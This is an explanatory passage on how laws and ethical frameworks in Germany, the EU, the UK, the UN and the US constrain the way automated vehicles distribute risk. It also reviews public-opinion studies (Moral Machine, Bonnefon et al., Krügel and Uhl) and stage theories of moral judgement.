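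The general traffic code requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children and older people. An automated car therefore has good reason to recognise a child in ordinary driving, but it is not allowed to weight her life by her age once danger to someone's life is unavoidable. This is difficult to implement in a planner with a single cost function, which has no obvious point at which to make that switch. A developer could let age affect the prediction of how people will move, since a child is more likely to run into the road, and leave it out of the harm estimate, as Geisslinger and colleagues do. That seems the safest reading, although the prediction can still influence whom the car endangers.

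The second condition was also written with definite harms in mind. It clearly requires a car to hit a fence instead of a person, but it is much less clear whether the car must wreck itself against the fence to avoid a one in ten million chance of killing someone. The Act gives no figure for how small the chance of a death must be before it can be traded against other things, so developers have to choose one.

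The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a binding ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. Like Lawlor's similar rule about swerving, the ordinance does not define how small a risk counts as no danger.

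Under the ordinance, if the car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it may not rank the protection of those people below that of its occupants. A manufacturer could not lawfully sell a car in Germany that kept going in Berkey's bus case because it put its own passenger first. A car could comply by treating everyone equally or by putting outsiders first. The clause covers only danger to life. For lesser injuries, a general instruction gives the highest priority to the safety of road users, bystanders and occupants together, without ranking them against one another.

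German law also covers cases where the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as when a parked van blocks the lane beside a solid line. The car must put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", which means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who can approve it remotely. A car behind a slow cyclist can still continue lawfully, so it has no such reason to request approval. The 2021 bill defined the minimal-risk condition only in terms of the safety of other road users and third parties, but the definition in force also includes the vehicle's occupants.

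### From a legal phrase to a test

Engineers need a numerical threshold to test whether a car "does not endanger others", and the ordinance sets one for right of way. Where the car must yield, for example at a pedestrian crossing or a junction, it must not endanger or obstruct the person with priority, and its calculated time to collision must stay above three seconds.

The ordinance does not specify whether three seconds must remain when the crossing starts or when it ends. Suppose the automated car is waiting to cross a main road while another car approaches at 50 km/h. The other car covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so if the time is measured at the start, a tester could place that car 35 metres away and check that the automated car stays put. If the automated car needs four seconds to clear the junction and three seconds must still remain at the end, the other car has to be at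 least 97 metres away when the crossing starts. For pedestrians, the result also depends on the assumed speed, since someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres in three seconds and a child running at 3 metres per second covers 9. A tester has to fix these assumptions before judging whether the automated car meets the requirement.

A manufacturer may also depart from the three seconds if it gives sufficient reasons and documents them through a systematic safety assessment that reflects the state of the art. The ordinance treats the state of the art as met if the manufacturer follows ISO 26262, an international standard on functional safety. That standard mainly covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, but a car whose electronics work perfectly can still pull out two seconds ahead of a cyclist because someone chose that figure. The clause therefore sets a required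 outcome, but for a manufacturer that wants a different figure, it is closer to a documentation duty. How strict it is depends on what the regulator accepts as sufficient.

Elsewhere, the ordinance requires the car to weigh the risks to everything the law protects, predict how others will move, and choose a manoeuvre that fits the result. The only input it fixes is that the car must assume other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, a car braking that hard stops in about 9.6 metres. If an automated car following at the same speed takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 19 metres, so the gap must be at least 9.4 metres. With a one-second reaction time, the gap must be about 16 metres. The manufacturer has to justify the reaction time and the automated car's braking rate. The ordinance sets no comparable rule for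 weighing the predicted risks, which is the part that the ethical theories dispute.

The overall safety threshold is vaguer still. The federal motor authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, must find that operating a vehicle does not endanger life or limb before approving it, a standard no moving car could literally meet. The state-level authority approves the area where the vehicle will drive, and its test is more workable. The vehicle may not put people at considerably greater risk than the usual local traffic does. This test is weaker than the ethics commission's rule 2, because a robotaxi exactly as dangerous as local drivers could pass it but would fail rule 2.

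The manufacturer must also submit a safety concept, a functional description and a catalogue of test scenarios, and declare that the vehicle meets the requirements. The authority must approve later changes to the vehicle before they are used, which would presumably include new planner weights. It can also demand access to the software and algorithms. This access matters for evaluation because behaviour alone may not reveal a planner's purpose, as with the Google patent for driving next to a truck.

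### Rules outside Germany

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020. According to the summary in *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023), automated vehicles should reduce harm compared with conventional driving, and officials should consider carefully when a vehicle might be allowed to break a traffic rule. The group went further than the German commission on risk distribution. It recommended correcting for the unequal vulnerability of road users, so a car might behave differently around cyclists to give them the same protection as others. It also suggested that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash can be ethical if it follows from how the car distributes risk all the time. A developer who accepts this needs no separate module for dilemmas, but must be able to defend how the car distributes risk in everyday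 driving.

Those recommendations are not law. The EU's binding text is Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers type approval, the procedure for clearing a vehicle design for sale across the EU. It sets limits very similar to Germany's, barring both weighting people by personal characteristics and ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. In May 2026, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reported that driverless vehicles could still get EU type approval only in small series of up to 1,500 a year.

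The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets an overall standard instead of prohibiting particular choices. The government must publish a statement of safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer than they would be without these vehicles. Because both aims concern overall safety, a fleet could meet them while making cyclists slightly less safe if car occupants gained more, unless the principles prevent this.

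The Act also counts a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Until the statement takes effect, developers know the two aims but not how officials will judge whether a vehicle meets them.

The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules scheduled a June 2026 vote on a global regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies mainly on a safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), tests, and reporting on vehicles in use. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so this one could not bind any manufacturer before the end of 2026, and it would then apply only in countries that adopt it.

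The United States has no federal standard for how an automated car should drive. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards that mostly concern equipment and crash protection. According to an opinion piece in Streetsblog, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said in July 2026 that it was accelerating work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, shortly after it warned of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. The announcement does not bind manufacturers, and NHTSA would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments before issuing a standard.

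The piece argues that the standards should require manufacturers to identify situations in which ordinary driving rules conflict with emergency directions or with the safety of people outside the car, and then demonstrate what the car does. It also argues that regulators need evidence of safe behaviour but not every line of software. Demonstrations are probably enough to catch a car that blocks an ambulance, but a small, consistent shift of risk towards cyclists would be harder to detect from them alone. The German power to inspect algorithms has an advantage in such cases.

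ISO 39003, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization, is the only international standard specifically about ethical considerations in automated driving. It gives manufacturers guidance on how to consider ethical questions during design but does not prescribe what the car should do, so two companies could both follow it and sell cars that treat the same cyclist differently. A company can declare for itself that it follows the guidance.

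| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who has to act | What it mainly fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission's rules | No | Nobody is obliged | Aims and a few prohibitions |
| German Act and ordinance | Yes | Manufacturers, vehicle keepers, technical supervisors | Some outcomes, plus process and documentation |
| EU expert group's recommendations | No | Nobody is obliged | Aims and process |
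| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Manufacturers seeking EU approval | Some outcomes, plus tests and process |
| UK Act | Yes, in stages | Government, then authorised companies | An overall outcome |
| UN regulation | Not before the end of 2026 | Manufacturers in countries that apply it | Mostly process and tests |
| US federal performance standards | Not yet | Manufacturers, once in force | Undecided |
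| ISO 39003 | No | Companies that choose to follow it | Process |

### Who should decide the rest

At least in Germany and under EU approval, these instruments bar designers from ranking lives by age or putting passengers' lives above everyone else's. None of them specifies how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable to avoid a given delay, or how to divide risk between the cyclist and an oncoming driver once both are above the legal minimum. At present, the manufacturer usually sets those numbers.

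Manufacturers know best what their sensors and brakes can do. But they also sell to passengers, so they have a reason to favour passengers wherever the law permits. Berkey's doubts about voluntary restraint apply here and are a reason for a common legal requirement.

Owners have a weaker claim to decide how a car distributes risk. Someone who sets her car to "passenger first" moves danger onto a cyclist who had no say in it. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gives personal freedom of choice a large role, but balances it against the freedom and safety of others. An owner can reasonably choose a slower route, or tell the car to stay behind cyclists where it might have overtaken. She also has a financial interest in how the car distributes risk, because German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for damage without fault, even when the automation caused it. That is a reason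 to let her see how the car distributes risk, but not to let her change it in ways that put strangers in more danger.

Reed and colleagues argue that the communities where these vehicles drive should help shape how they behave. They propose "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of the behaviour that society wants, which should have democratic legitimacy. To try this out, they surveyed more than 2,000 people and ran two workshops about a self-driving city bus. Workshop participants strongly suggested that the bus must always obey the road rules, but survey respondents preferred breaking a rule to causing an injury. The researchers think some of the variation in responses may be because people understood the scenarios differently. Consultation can inform the decision about what the bus does, but an official still has to make it.

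A parliament has the best claim to decide whose safety counts and which grounds for discrimination are forbidden, because these questions concern equal standing and hardly depend on engineering. It is badly placed to set numerical limits, such as two seconds or three, or to revise them when braking systems improve. Germany divided the work in roughly this way. An Act contains the prohibitions, a ministerial ordinance that needed the consent of the Bundesrat (the chamber of the federal states) sets the numbers, and an authority does the checking.

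That arrangement is weak on publicity. The ethics commission wanted the guidance for programming these vehicles to be as transparent as possible, communicated to the public and reviewed by an independent body. With access to the algorithms, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt can check a manufacturer's weights, but cyclists still wouldn't learn what they are. The regulator could publish a limit on the risk that an overtaking car may add for the person it passes, and manufacturers would be free to add less. Setting the limit would still be a moral judgement, but people outside the company could see it and object to it.

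## Using public moral judgements to set the rules

An official setting a limit on the risk an overtaking car may add for a cyclist could start by asking people how much they would accept. Since 2015, researchers have asked millions of people about automated vehicles, mostly about dilemma cases. How an official can use the answers depends on how the researchers asked the questions.

| Method | What respondents do | What the answers can show | Main weakness |
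|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score an action or a car on a scale | Whether people approve, and how strongly | People give up nothing for a high score |
| Forced choice | Pick one of two outcomes, many times over | How far each feature sways the choice | Nobody can pick a third option |
| Positioning | Place a car between other road users | How people divide risk | Respondents must understand small probabilities |
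| Attribute scoring | Score how relevant harm, delay and so on are | What a rule should take into account | A relevance score is not a weight |
| Driving simulator | Steer through a crash scenario | What people do within seconds | Habit gets mixed up with moral choice |

### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of about 1,900 US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on the number of pedestrians saved, and in the second survey (451 people), only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

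In the third survey, 259 people imagined a family member in the car with them. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. An algorithm that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car participants would buy themselves.

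Participants also disliked regulation, which governments often use to solve this kind of problem. In the fifth survey (376 people), average support for legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring self-sacrificing cars could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of a safer technology.

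The worry is reasonable, but the surveys are weak evidence of how long the delay would be. Participants had just read about a crash in which the car would kill them, which makes a very rare event seem central to the product. The researchers did not observe any actual purchases, and they say that early opinion on a new public issue may not last. Robotaxis also change the question, because their passengers buy a ride and may never think about how the car is programmed.

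### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website on which visitors decided what a car with failed brakes should do. Each scene offered two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved, and the people and animals at risk varied from scene to scene. In 2018, its creators reported in *Nature* that they had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

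The researchers used conjoint analysis to study the choices. This method estimates the effect of one feature when several vary at once. To find the effect of age, for example, they compared how often visitors spared a group when it was young and when it was old. The other features varied randomly, so their effects roughly cancelled out over many scenes. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) summarise the recurring preferences as sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and younger people over older ones. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries.

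The visitors were volunteers who had found the website, and the size of the sample, 40 million decisions, does not make it more representative. The outcomes in the scenes were also certain, so the scenes have the same limits as the trolley cases described earlier.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised a more specific objection in *Nature* in 2020. They argued that because the Moral Machine made visitors choose whom to save, it could not show whether visitors wanted the car to consider features such as age and gender at all. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating people equally, most of their participants chose it for such features. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) responded for the original team in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, citing methodological work on conjoint analysis. That method can capture a preference for equal treatment to some extent.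 If visitors had ignored gender, for example, its estimated effect would have been close to zero.

The two results are compatible, since a person may lean towards saving a child when forced to choose and still think that a car should not have a rule about age. Someone writing a rule needs to know what people think the rule should be. Their forced choices are useful as a warning, because a system that learns from them (covered in a later section) would learn an age preference that German law forbids it to act on.

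### Letting owners choose the setting

If people disagree about what a car should do, a manufacturer could let each owner decide. Bonnefon and colleagues' case of one passenger and ten pedestrians shows how this could leave everyone worse off. Suppose that eleven people are each equally likely to be in any of the eleven positions. Each person's chance of dying is ten in eleven if every car protects its passenger, but one in eleven if every car sacrifices its passenger. An owner who switches only her own car to self-protection survives whenever she is the passenger, and her risk as a pedestrian stays the same because it depends on other people's cars. Each owner therefore has a reason to switch, and if they all do, everyone's chance of dying rises to ten in eleven.

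The fourth survey suggests that many people would switch, though it didn't give respondents real settings to choose from. In Germany, a setting that ranked other people's lives below the passenger's would be unlawful anyway.

An owner might instead want a car that puts outsiders first. But that setting would also apply to her child, or to a friend who borrowed the car, and participants in the third survey approved less of sacrificing the passengers when they imagined a relative on board.

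Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picked a setting would be to blame for its consequences. Some of the blame would probably shift to her. But she may have little idea what the setting does, since changing only the speed reversed the choices that Evans and colleagues' two profiles produced. That is another reason to let owners choose only settings that make the trip somewhat slower or less comfortable for the people in the car.

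### Asking about risk instead of certain death

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, used a situation closer to ordinary driving. They showed people in Germany a yellow automated car travelling between two other road users and asked them to place it anywhere across 99 steps. Moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and red bars showed the probabilities. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision. The researchers varied the number of people in the other cars, replaced one car with a cyclist in some versions, and asked some participants to imagine that they were in the yellow car.

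Participants moved the yellow car slightly away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though this made a crash more likely overall. When nobody was in the yellow car, its distance from the fuller vehicle grew by 2.33 steps for each unit of imbalance, so a vehicle with five people got about nine more steps of room than one with the same number of people as its neighbour. When participants imagined themselves inside the yellow car, the distance grew by 2.03 steps per unit, which was not significantly different.

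A cyclist got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). The difference became significant when the car held four or five people. Participants were told that every collision killed everyone involved, so the cyclist's greater vulnerability cannot easily explain the extra room. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how people would weigh a likely bruise against an unlikely death, a trade-off that a planner constantly has to make.

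Krügel and Uhl used two control questions to check whether people understood the task. Of 4,104 people, only 1,807 answered both correctly and entered the study. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 participants to find the safest position for themselves as passengers, and on average they put the car almost exactly in the middle. The remaining answers therefore seem to come from people who understood the picture. Krügel and Uhl also call the sample representative, but that is doubtful after losing 56% of the people who started.

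They suggest that the social dilemma may be weaker when people face a risk instead of certain death, since participants accepted some danger to themselves. People who refuse to die for ten strangers might still accept a slightly higher chance of dying for them. This is plausible, but the experiment tested where people think the car *should* drive, not which car they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants also approved of sacrifice when they imagined themselves in the car, and became selfish only when asked about buying. A fair comparison would show people the same probabilities and ask whether they would ride in the car.

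### Judging the driver, the rule and the outcome

The Agent-Deed-Consequence model was designed to cover the most common driving situations, which involve no visible trade-off between lives. According to the model, people judge a situation by combining the driver's character and intentions, whether the action follows the rules, and how things turn out. These elements come from virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism, respectively.

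Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tested it on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor crash. In the other, a man is taking a cat to the vet. Each participant read one version of each story and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 to 10.

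All three components affected the ratings. Rule-following explained about 10% of the variation, character 5% and outcome 4%. A good parent who sped up got nearly the same rating as a bad parent who stopped (4.59 and 4.67). The philosophers' preferred ethical theory did not detectably change how they weighed the components. When the two stories were analysed separately, the model explained about half of the variation in the school story but only 8% in the cat story, which was not statistically significant, so the cat story contributed very little despite being half of the test material.

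Cecchini and colleagues then repeated the test with 457 professional ethicists, who either read the two stories or watched them as computer-generated clips. They also showed 146 students clips of five stories on a 360-degree screen. The table gives the difference in rating, in points out of ten, between the good and bad versions of each component. The students' figures are for personal acceptability.

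| Component | 2025, text, philosophers | 2026, text, ethicists | 2026, video, ethicists | 2026, 360-degree screen, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's character | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Following the rule | 2.7 | −1.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Outcome | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Character had the most consistent effect, with a standardised size (Cohen's d, where 0.8 is conventionally large) of 1.21 for the ethicists overall and 1.16 for the students. Among the students, rule-following and outcome had much smaller effects, at about 0.3 each.

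The second row is troubling because the philosophers who read the stories in 2025 strongly preferred drivers who followed the rule, while the ethicists who read nearly the same stories in 2026 preferred drivers who broke it. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, though they suggest that readers may have seen running a stop sign as a minor, conventional offence. They also see the lack of difference between followers of rival ethical theories as encouraging for building shared judgements into a car. I am more cautious, because two similar groups of experts disagreed about whether obeying a traffic rule makes conduct better or worse.

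This model poses two further problems for a rule writer. First, the drivers in the studies were human, and the bad ones were cruel to a child or a dog, which probably inflated the effect of character. An automated car has no such traits, although people may read its abrupt braking as aggressive or its habit of giving way as kind. Second, the studies used actual outcomes, but a car has to choose before it knows whether anything will go wrong, and people tend to judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest using expected consequences instead. Until a study does so, the existing ones are more useful for predicting how bystanders will react to a car than for setting its speed.

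### Scoring what the car should consider

Augmented Utilitarianism begins a step earlier, by asking what a rule should take into account. It is a framework for writing society's values as an adjustable formula, an example of the ethical goal functions mentioned in the previous section. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, give its simplest form as

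$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(A_i(x))$$

Here $x$ is a state of the world, $A_i(x)$ is the amount of attribute $i$ in that state, such as physical harm or delay, $u_i$ converts that amount into a value, and $w_i$ is the attribute's weight. A planner would search for the trajectory with the highest $U$, much as it otherwise minimizes a cost function.

To find the attributes, Gros and colleagues took a starting list from biomedical ethics and showed traffic scenes to 100 people under 35, recruited on a campus. Participants scored how relevant each attribute was to each scene, from 1 to 5. Half the scenes were critical, meaning harm was likely, and half were ordinary.

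| Attribute | Critical scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Whether the car acts legally | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car differed most clearly between dilemmas and ordinary driving. This suggests that answers about dilemmas are a poor guide to ordinary driving, where people cared more about the law and damage to the car. Social status ranked last in both kinds of scene, though it had ranked fifth in the Moral Machine. Gros and colleagues think their younger European sample may partly explain this, but they also think the Moral Machine's two-way choice pushed people to pick the least bad option.

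They judged the method by whether scores varied between attributes, whether participants found the scenes relevant, and whether participants could add anything that was missing. The method met all three criteria. About 80% of the answers on relevance were "yes" or "maybe". Participants added two attributes, environmental harm and energy efficiency, but were almost evenly split on whether the original list was complete.

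These standards are easy to meet, and none of them tests whether the scores predict what a participant would want the car to do in a new scene. The scores also aren't weights. Physical harm scores 4.61 and arrival time 1.99, but we can't use those scores to work out how many seconds of avoided delay would justify a one in a million chance of hitting someone. The method is a good way to find out what the rule writers forgot, but they will need a different one to set $w_i$.

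### How the question changes the answer

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019), Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues report seven studies that used pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first, participants chose whether a car would kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. Among the 609 people analysed, those given five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those given thirty seconds.

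People's choices also depended on the role they imagined themselves in. The clearest evidence comes from the seventh study, in a Danish laboratory, where 128 participants each made 84 decisions. Those who had plenty of time to decide sacrificed pedestrians in 43% of cases when they imagined being a pedestrian, 50% when they imagined being an observer and 58% when they imagined being a passenger. So a survey that addresses its respondents as future passengers will make cars that endanger pedestrians look more acceptable, even if every respondent answers sincerely.

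Small details of the pictures had effects of a similar size. In the fifth study (302 people), moving the passenger from the front seat to the back roughly doubled the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian, though the car drove itself in both versions and had no steering wheel. Participants apparently treated a person in the "driver's" seat as partly responsible. In the sixth study (608 people), participants seemed less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed at a red light. The researchers suspected that people had misread the light as applying to the car, so they drew it more clearly for the seventh study. The effect then reversed, and the odds of sacrificing a pedestrian who broke the rule were 3.6 times as high as for one who did not.

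People also answer differently when the scenes are animated. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), 103 participants saw flat drawings of the traffic scenes and 101 saw 3D animations. In ordinary scenes, the animation group gave damage to the car a score of about 3.1, compared with 3.8 in the drawing group, and rated physical harm and vulnerability slightly higher. The researchers interpret this as a more utilitarian outlook, but the animation group also rated social status higher, which fits that interpretation less well. The researchers studied the two groups about a year apart and did not assign participants at random, so some of the difference in scores may come from differences between the participants.

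In a driving simulator, people act instead of answering a question, but this may not avoid these problems. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, had 31 undergraduates drive towards an oncoming bus and truck, one behind the other, with the brakes disabled. Two seconds before impact, the rear vehicle pulled into the participant's lane. The researchers counted avoiding the bus as the utilitarian choice, since it would carry more people. The share of utilitarian choices was 44% when the vehicles came into view four seconds away, 74% at five seconds and 61% at seven.

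That pattern doesn't show that more time simply produces more utilitarian choices. Participants also all saw the scenes in the same order, so practice could explain some of it. Which vehicle pulled out had a larger effect. When the truck pulled out, participants could spare the bus by going straight or swerving right, and 80% of choices did so. When the bus pulled out, sparing it generally meant steering left towards the truck, and only 40% of choices did so. Participants swerved right about twice as often as left, perhaps because they were used to driving on the right. Many of these apparent moral choices may therefore be steering habits, which there is no reason to build into a planner.

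### Whether public preferences should count

Krügel and Uhl offer one argument for using these preferences. Drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, they argue that imposing a risk on people can be acceptable if there is a consensus in favour of it. They suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could help build such a consensus. There is also a practical argument. Someone has to enter a number, and if nobody asks the public, the engineer who tunes the planner will enter her own preference, perhaps without realising it.

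But the average answer may not be one that everyone accepts. Suppose 90 of 100 respondents only drive and 10 cycle, and all the drivers accept a close pass while all the cyclists reject it. The average answer will favour the close pass even though the people who would bear the risk reject it. Under Scanlon's contractualism, their objection would keep its full weight however many drivers there were.

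Another objection is that preferences can be prejudiced or mistaken. LaCroix's point about dilemma benchmarks applies here, since matching a survey shows only that the car agrees with the respondents. Frank and colleagues add that a moral code derived from human decisions could reproduce the biases they measured. If people give one answer as passengers and another as pedestrians, it is unclear which answer is the public's view.

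Leaving the matter to experts would not remove this last difficulty, because the ethicists in Cecchini and colleagues' study rated rule-breaking above rule-following in text but below it on video. Several researchers favour a hybrid approach that combines lay intuitions with the judgement of ethicists, policymakers and engineers. That seems sensible, but it does not settle whose view prevails when they disagree. Gros and colleagues leave the choice of attributes to the legislator and decline to drop any themselves, even those that scored badly.

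How much weight public preferences should get probably depends on the question. A majority in favour would not make it right for a car to value a lawyer above a cashier, because that question concerns people's equal standing. But residents' preferences deserve a lot of weight in deciding whether their city should accept two more minor collisions a year to save them thousands of hours, because no expert knows the correct trade-off and the residents will live with the result. This holds only if the people exposed to the collisions are among those asked and can object to an unfair share of the risk.

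### A procedure for asking

Suppose a regulator wants to limit how cars overtake cyclists on roads with a dashed centre line. It could proceed as follows.

1. Settle first what is not open to a vote. In Germany that includes the legal prohibitions described in the previous section and any pass that breaks the minimum gap.

2. Ask about the remaining manoeuvres, with their risks and delays. In the cyclist example, the regulator would show the expected collisions of each kind for ten million middle passes, wide passes and waits, next to the delay that waiting causes. Respondents say which the car should do, and the regulator varies the delay and the severity of the injuries to find where they change their minds. "Treat everyone's risk the same" and "no preference" have to be available answers.

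3. Ask separately whether respondents would ride in such a car and whether they would accept the rule for every car. The first answer helps to predict take-up and should not set the risk limit.

4. Draw a random sample from the area where the cars will drive, then add extra cyclists, pedestrians, wheelchair users and people who never drive. Report each group's answers separately before averaging anything. Engineers should check that the options are physically possible, but their own preferences get no extra weight.

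5. Have each respondent answer as passenger, cyclist and oncoming driver, in random order and without a countdown. Randomly give some people text and others animation, and mirror the pictures. If the preferred option changes with the format, the regulator doesn't yet have an answer to that question.

6. Exclude answers from people who still misunderstand the risks after a second explanation, and publish how many there were and who they were. Krügel and Uhl's losses show how much this can change a sample. Be more careful with people who give the same score throughout. Pflanzer and colleagues removed 32 of them as probably careless but conceded that some may have held a firm conviction, and a follow-up question can often tell the two apart. Answers that rest on a forbidden ground, such as the cyclist's age, should not influence the limit. An unusual answer is not a reason for exclusion.

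7. Keep some scenes back and check whether the preferences estimated from the others predict the answers to them. If they do, give the official a range of acceptable limits, along with the objections of the group that would bear the most risk under each.

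## Stage-based accounts of moral judgement and what they can be used for

The surveys in the previous section mostly recorded what people want a car to do. Psychologists who study moral reasoning also ask why, and several of their theories divide moral judgement into stages. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used the word for levels of reasoning that people reach in order as they grow up. Other researchers use it for the steps of a single decision, which may take less than a second. Only Kohlberg's stages rank reasoning from worse to better, so a rule writer who confuses the two meanings of "stage" could wrongly assume that a later step in a decision is better reasoning than an earlier one.

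### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg set out his theory in 1969, building on Jean Piaget's work with children. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) summarises its six stages, which form three levels. Pre-conventional reasoning (Stages 1 and 2) concerns what happens to oneself. Conventional reasoning (Stages 3 and 4) appeals to other people's expectations or to the law. Post-conventional reasoning (Stages 5 and 6) appeals to principles that can justify or condemn the law itself. The table gives one invented reason per stage for yielding to a pedestrian at a crossing.

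| Stage | What the reasoning turns on | A driver's reason for yielding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | "I'd get a fine if I didn't." |
| 2 | Self-interest and exchange | "I stop for people so that they'll stop for me when I'm walking." |
| 3 | Approval and good relationships | "People would think badly of me if I drove on." |
| 4 | Law and social order | "The traffic code gives her priority, and crossings only work if drivers obey it." |
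| 5 | Fair agreements and individual rights | "Drivers and pedestrians could both accept this rule, and we should change it if it stops being fair." |
| 6 | Universal principles | "Her life matters as much as mine, whatever the code says." |

All six drivers stop, so the pedestrian could not tell them apart. A driver who keeps going could also give a Stage 4 reason, such as that traffic has a green light. *Expanding the empirical study of virtual reality beyond empathy* explains that a person's stage depends on how they reason, not on what they decide.

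Kohlberg measured stages of moral judgement with the Moral Judgment Interview. People hear hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and justify their answers in their own words. A scorer matches each justification to a stage. James Rest's Defining Issues Test replaces the open answers with a multiple-choice form. Each dilemma comes with 12 statements about what might matter. The respondent decides what the character should do, rates how important each statement is, and ranks the top four. A few statements are meaningless, to catch people who are not answering seriously.

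The most widely used result is the P-score, which measures how much weight someone gives to post-conventional considerations:

$$P = 10\sum_{i=1}^{4}(5-i)\,S_i$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if the statement in place $i$ belongs to Stage 5 or 6, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dilemma is whether to cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. A driver ranks "Would cyclists and drivers both accept this rule?" first (Stage 5), "What does the code require?" second (Stage 4), "Does everyone's safety count equally?" third (Stage 6) and "Will the driver behind be annoyed?" fourth (Stage 3). Her score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60, whether or not she decides to cross the line, because the formula does not include the decision.

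A P-score does not assign a person to a single stage. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* describes a revision of Kohlberg's theory by "neo-Kohlbergians", who argue that people do not always rely on one level of reasoning. For example, the same driver may think about fines on a motorway and about fairness outside a school.

### The steps of a single decision

Rest also divided a moral decision into four components. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) lists them as recognising a moral issue, judging which action is right, forming an intention to do it, and acting. A driver can fail to yield to a pedestrian at any of these points. He may not notice her, think she ought to wait, put his appointment first, or brake too late.

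An evaluator can use a similar list to locate a vehicle's failure. The car's perception may have missed the pedestrian, its cost function may have given too little weight to her risk, or its brakes may have responded late. The list fits vehicles imperfectly because a planner usually adds risk and delay into one score, without separate steps for judging what is right and deciding whether to do it.

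Rhim and colleagues propose a four-step framework for crash dilemmas. A person first frames the issue, taking in who is in danger and how serious the situation seems. The person then makes an intuitive judgement, which may include guilt, empathy or anger. In the third step, rational judgement, the person may weigh consequences, blame and traffic law. Finally, the person forms an intention about what the car should do.

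In Rhim and colleagues' account, how serious a situation seems depends on its perceived moral intensity. This covers the size, likelihood, timing and concentration of the harm, how close the person judging feels to the victim, and how much other people agree about the act. Someone who imagines herself as the passenger therefore frames a crash differently from a bystander. Rhim and colleagues use this to explain why people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but would not buy one themselves.

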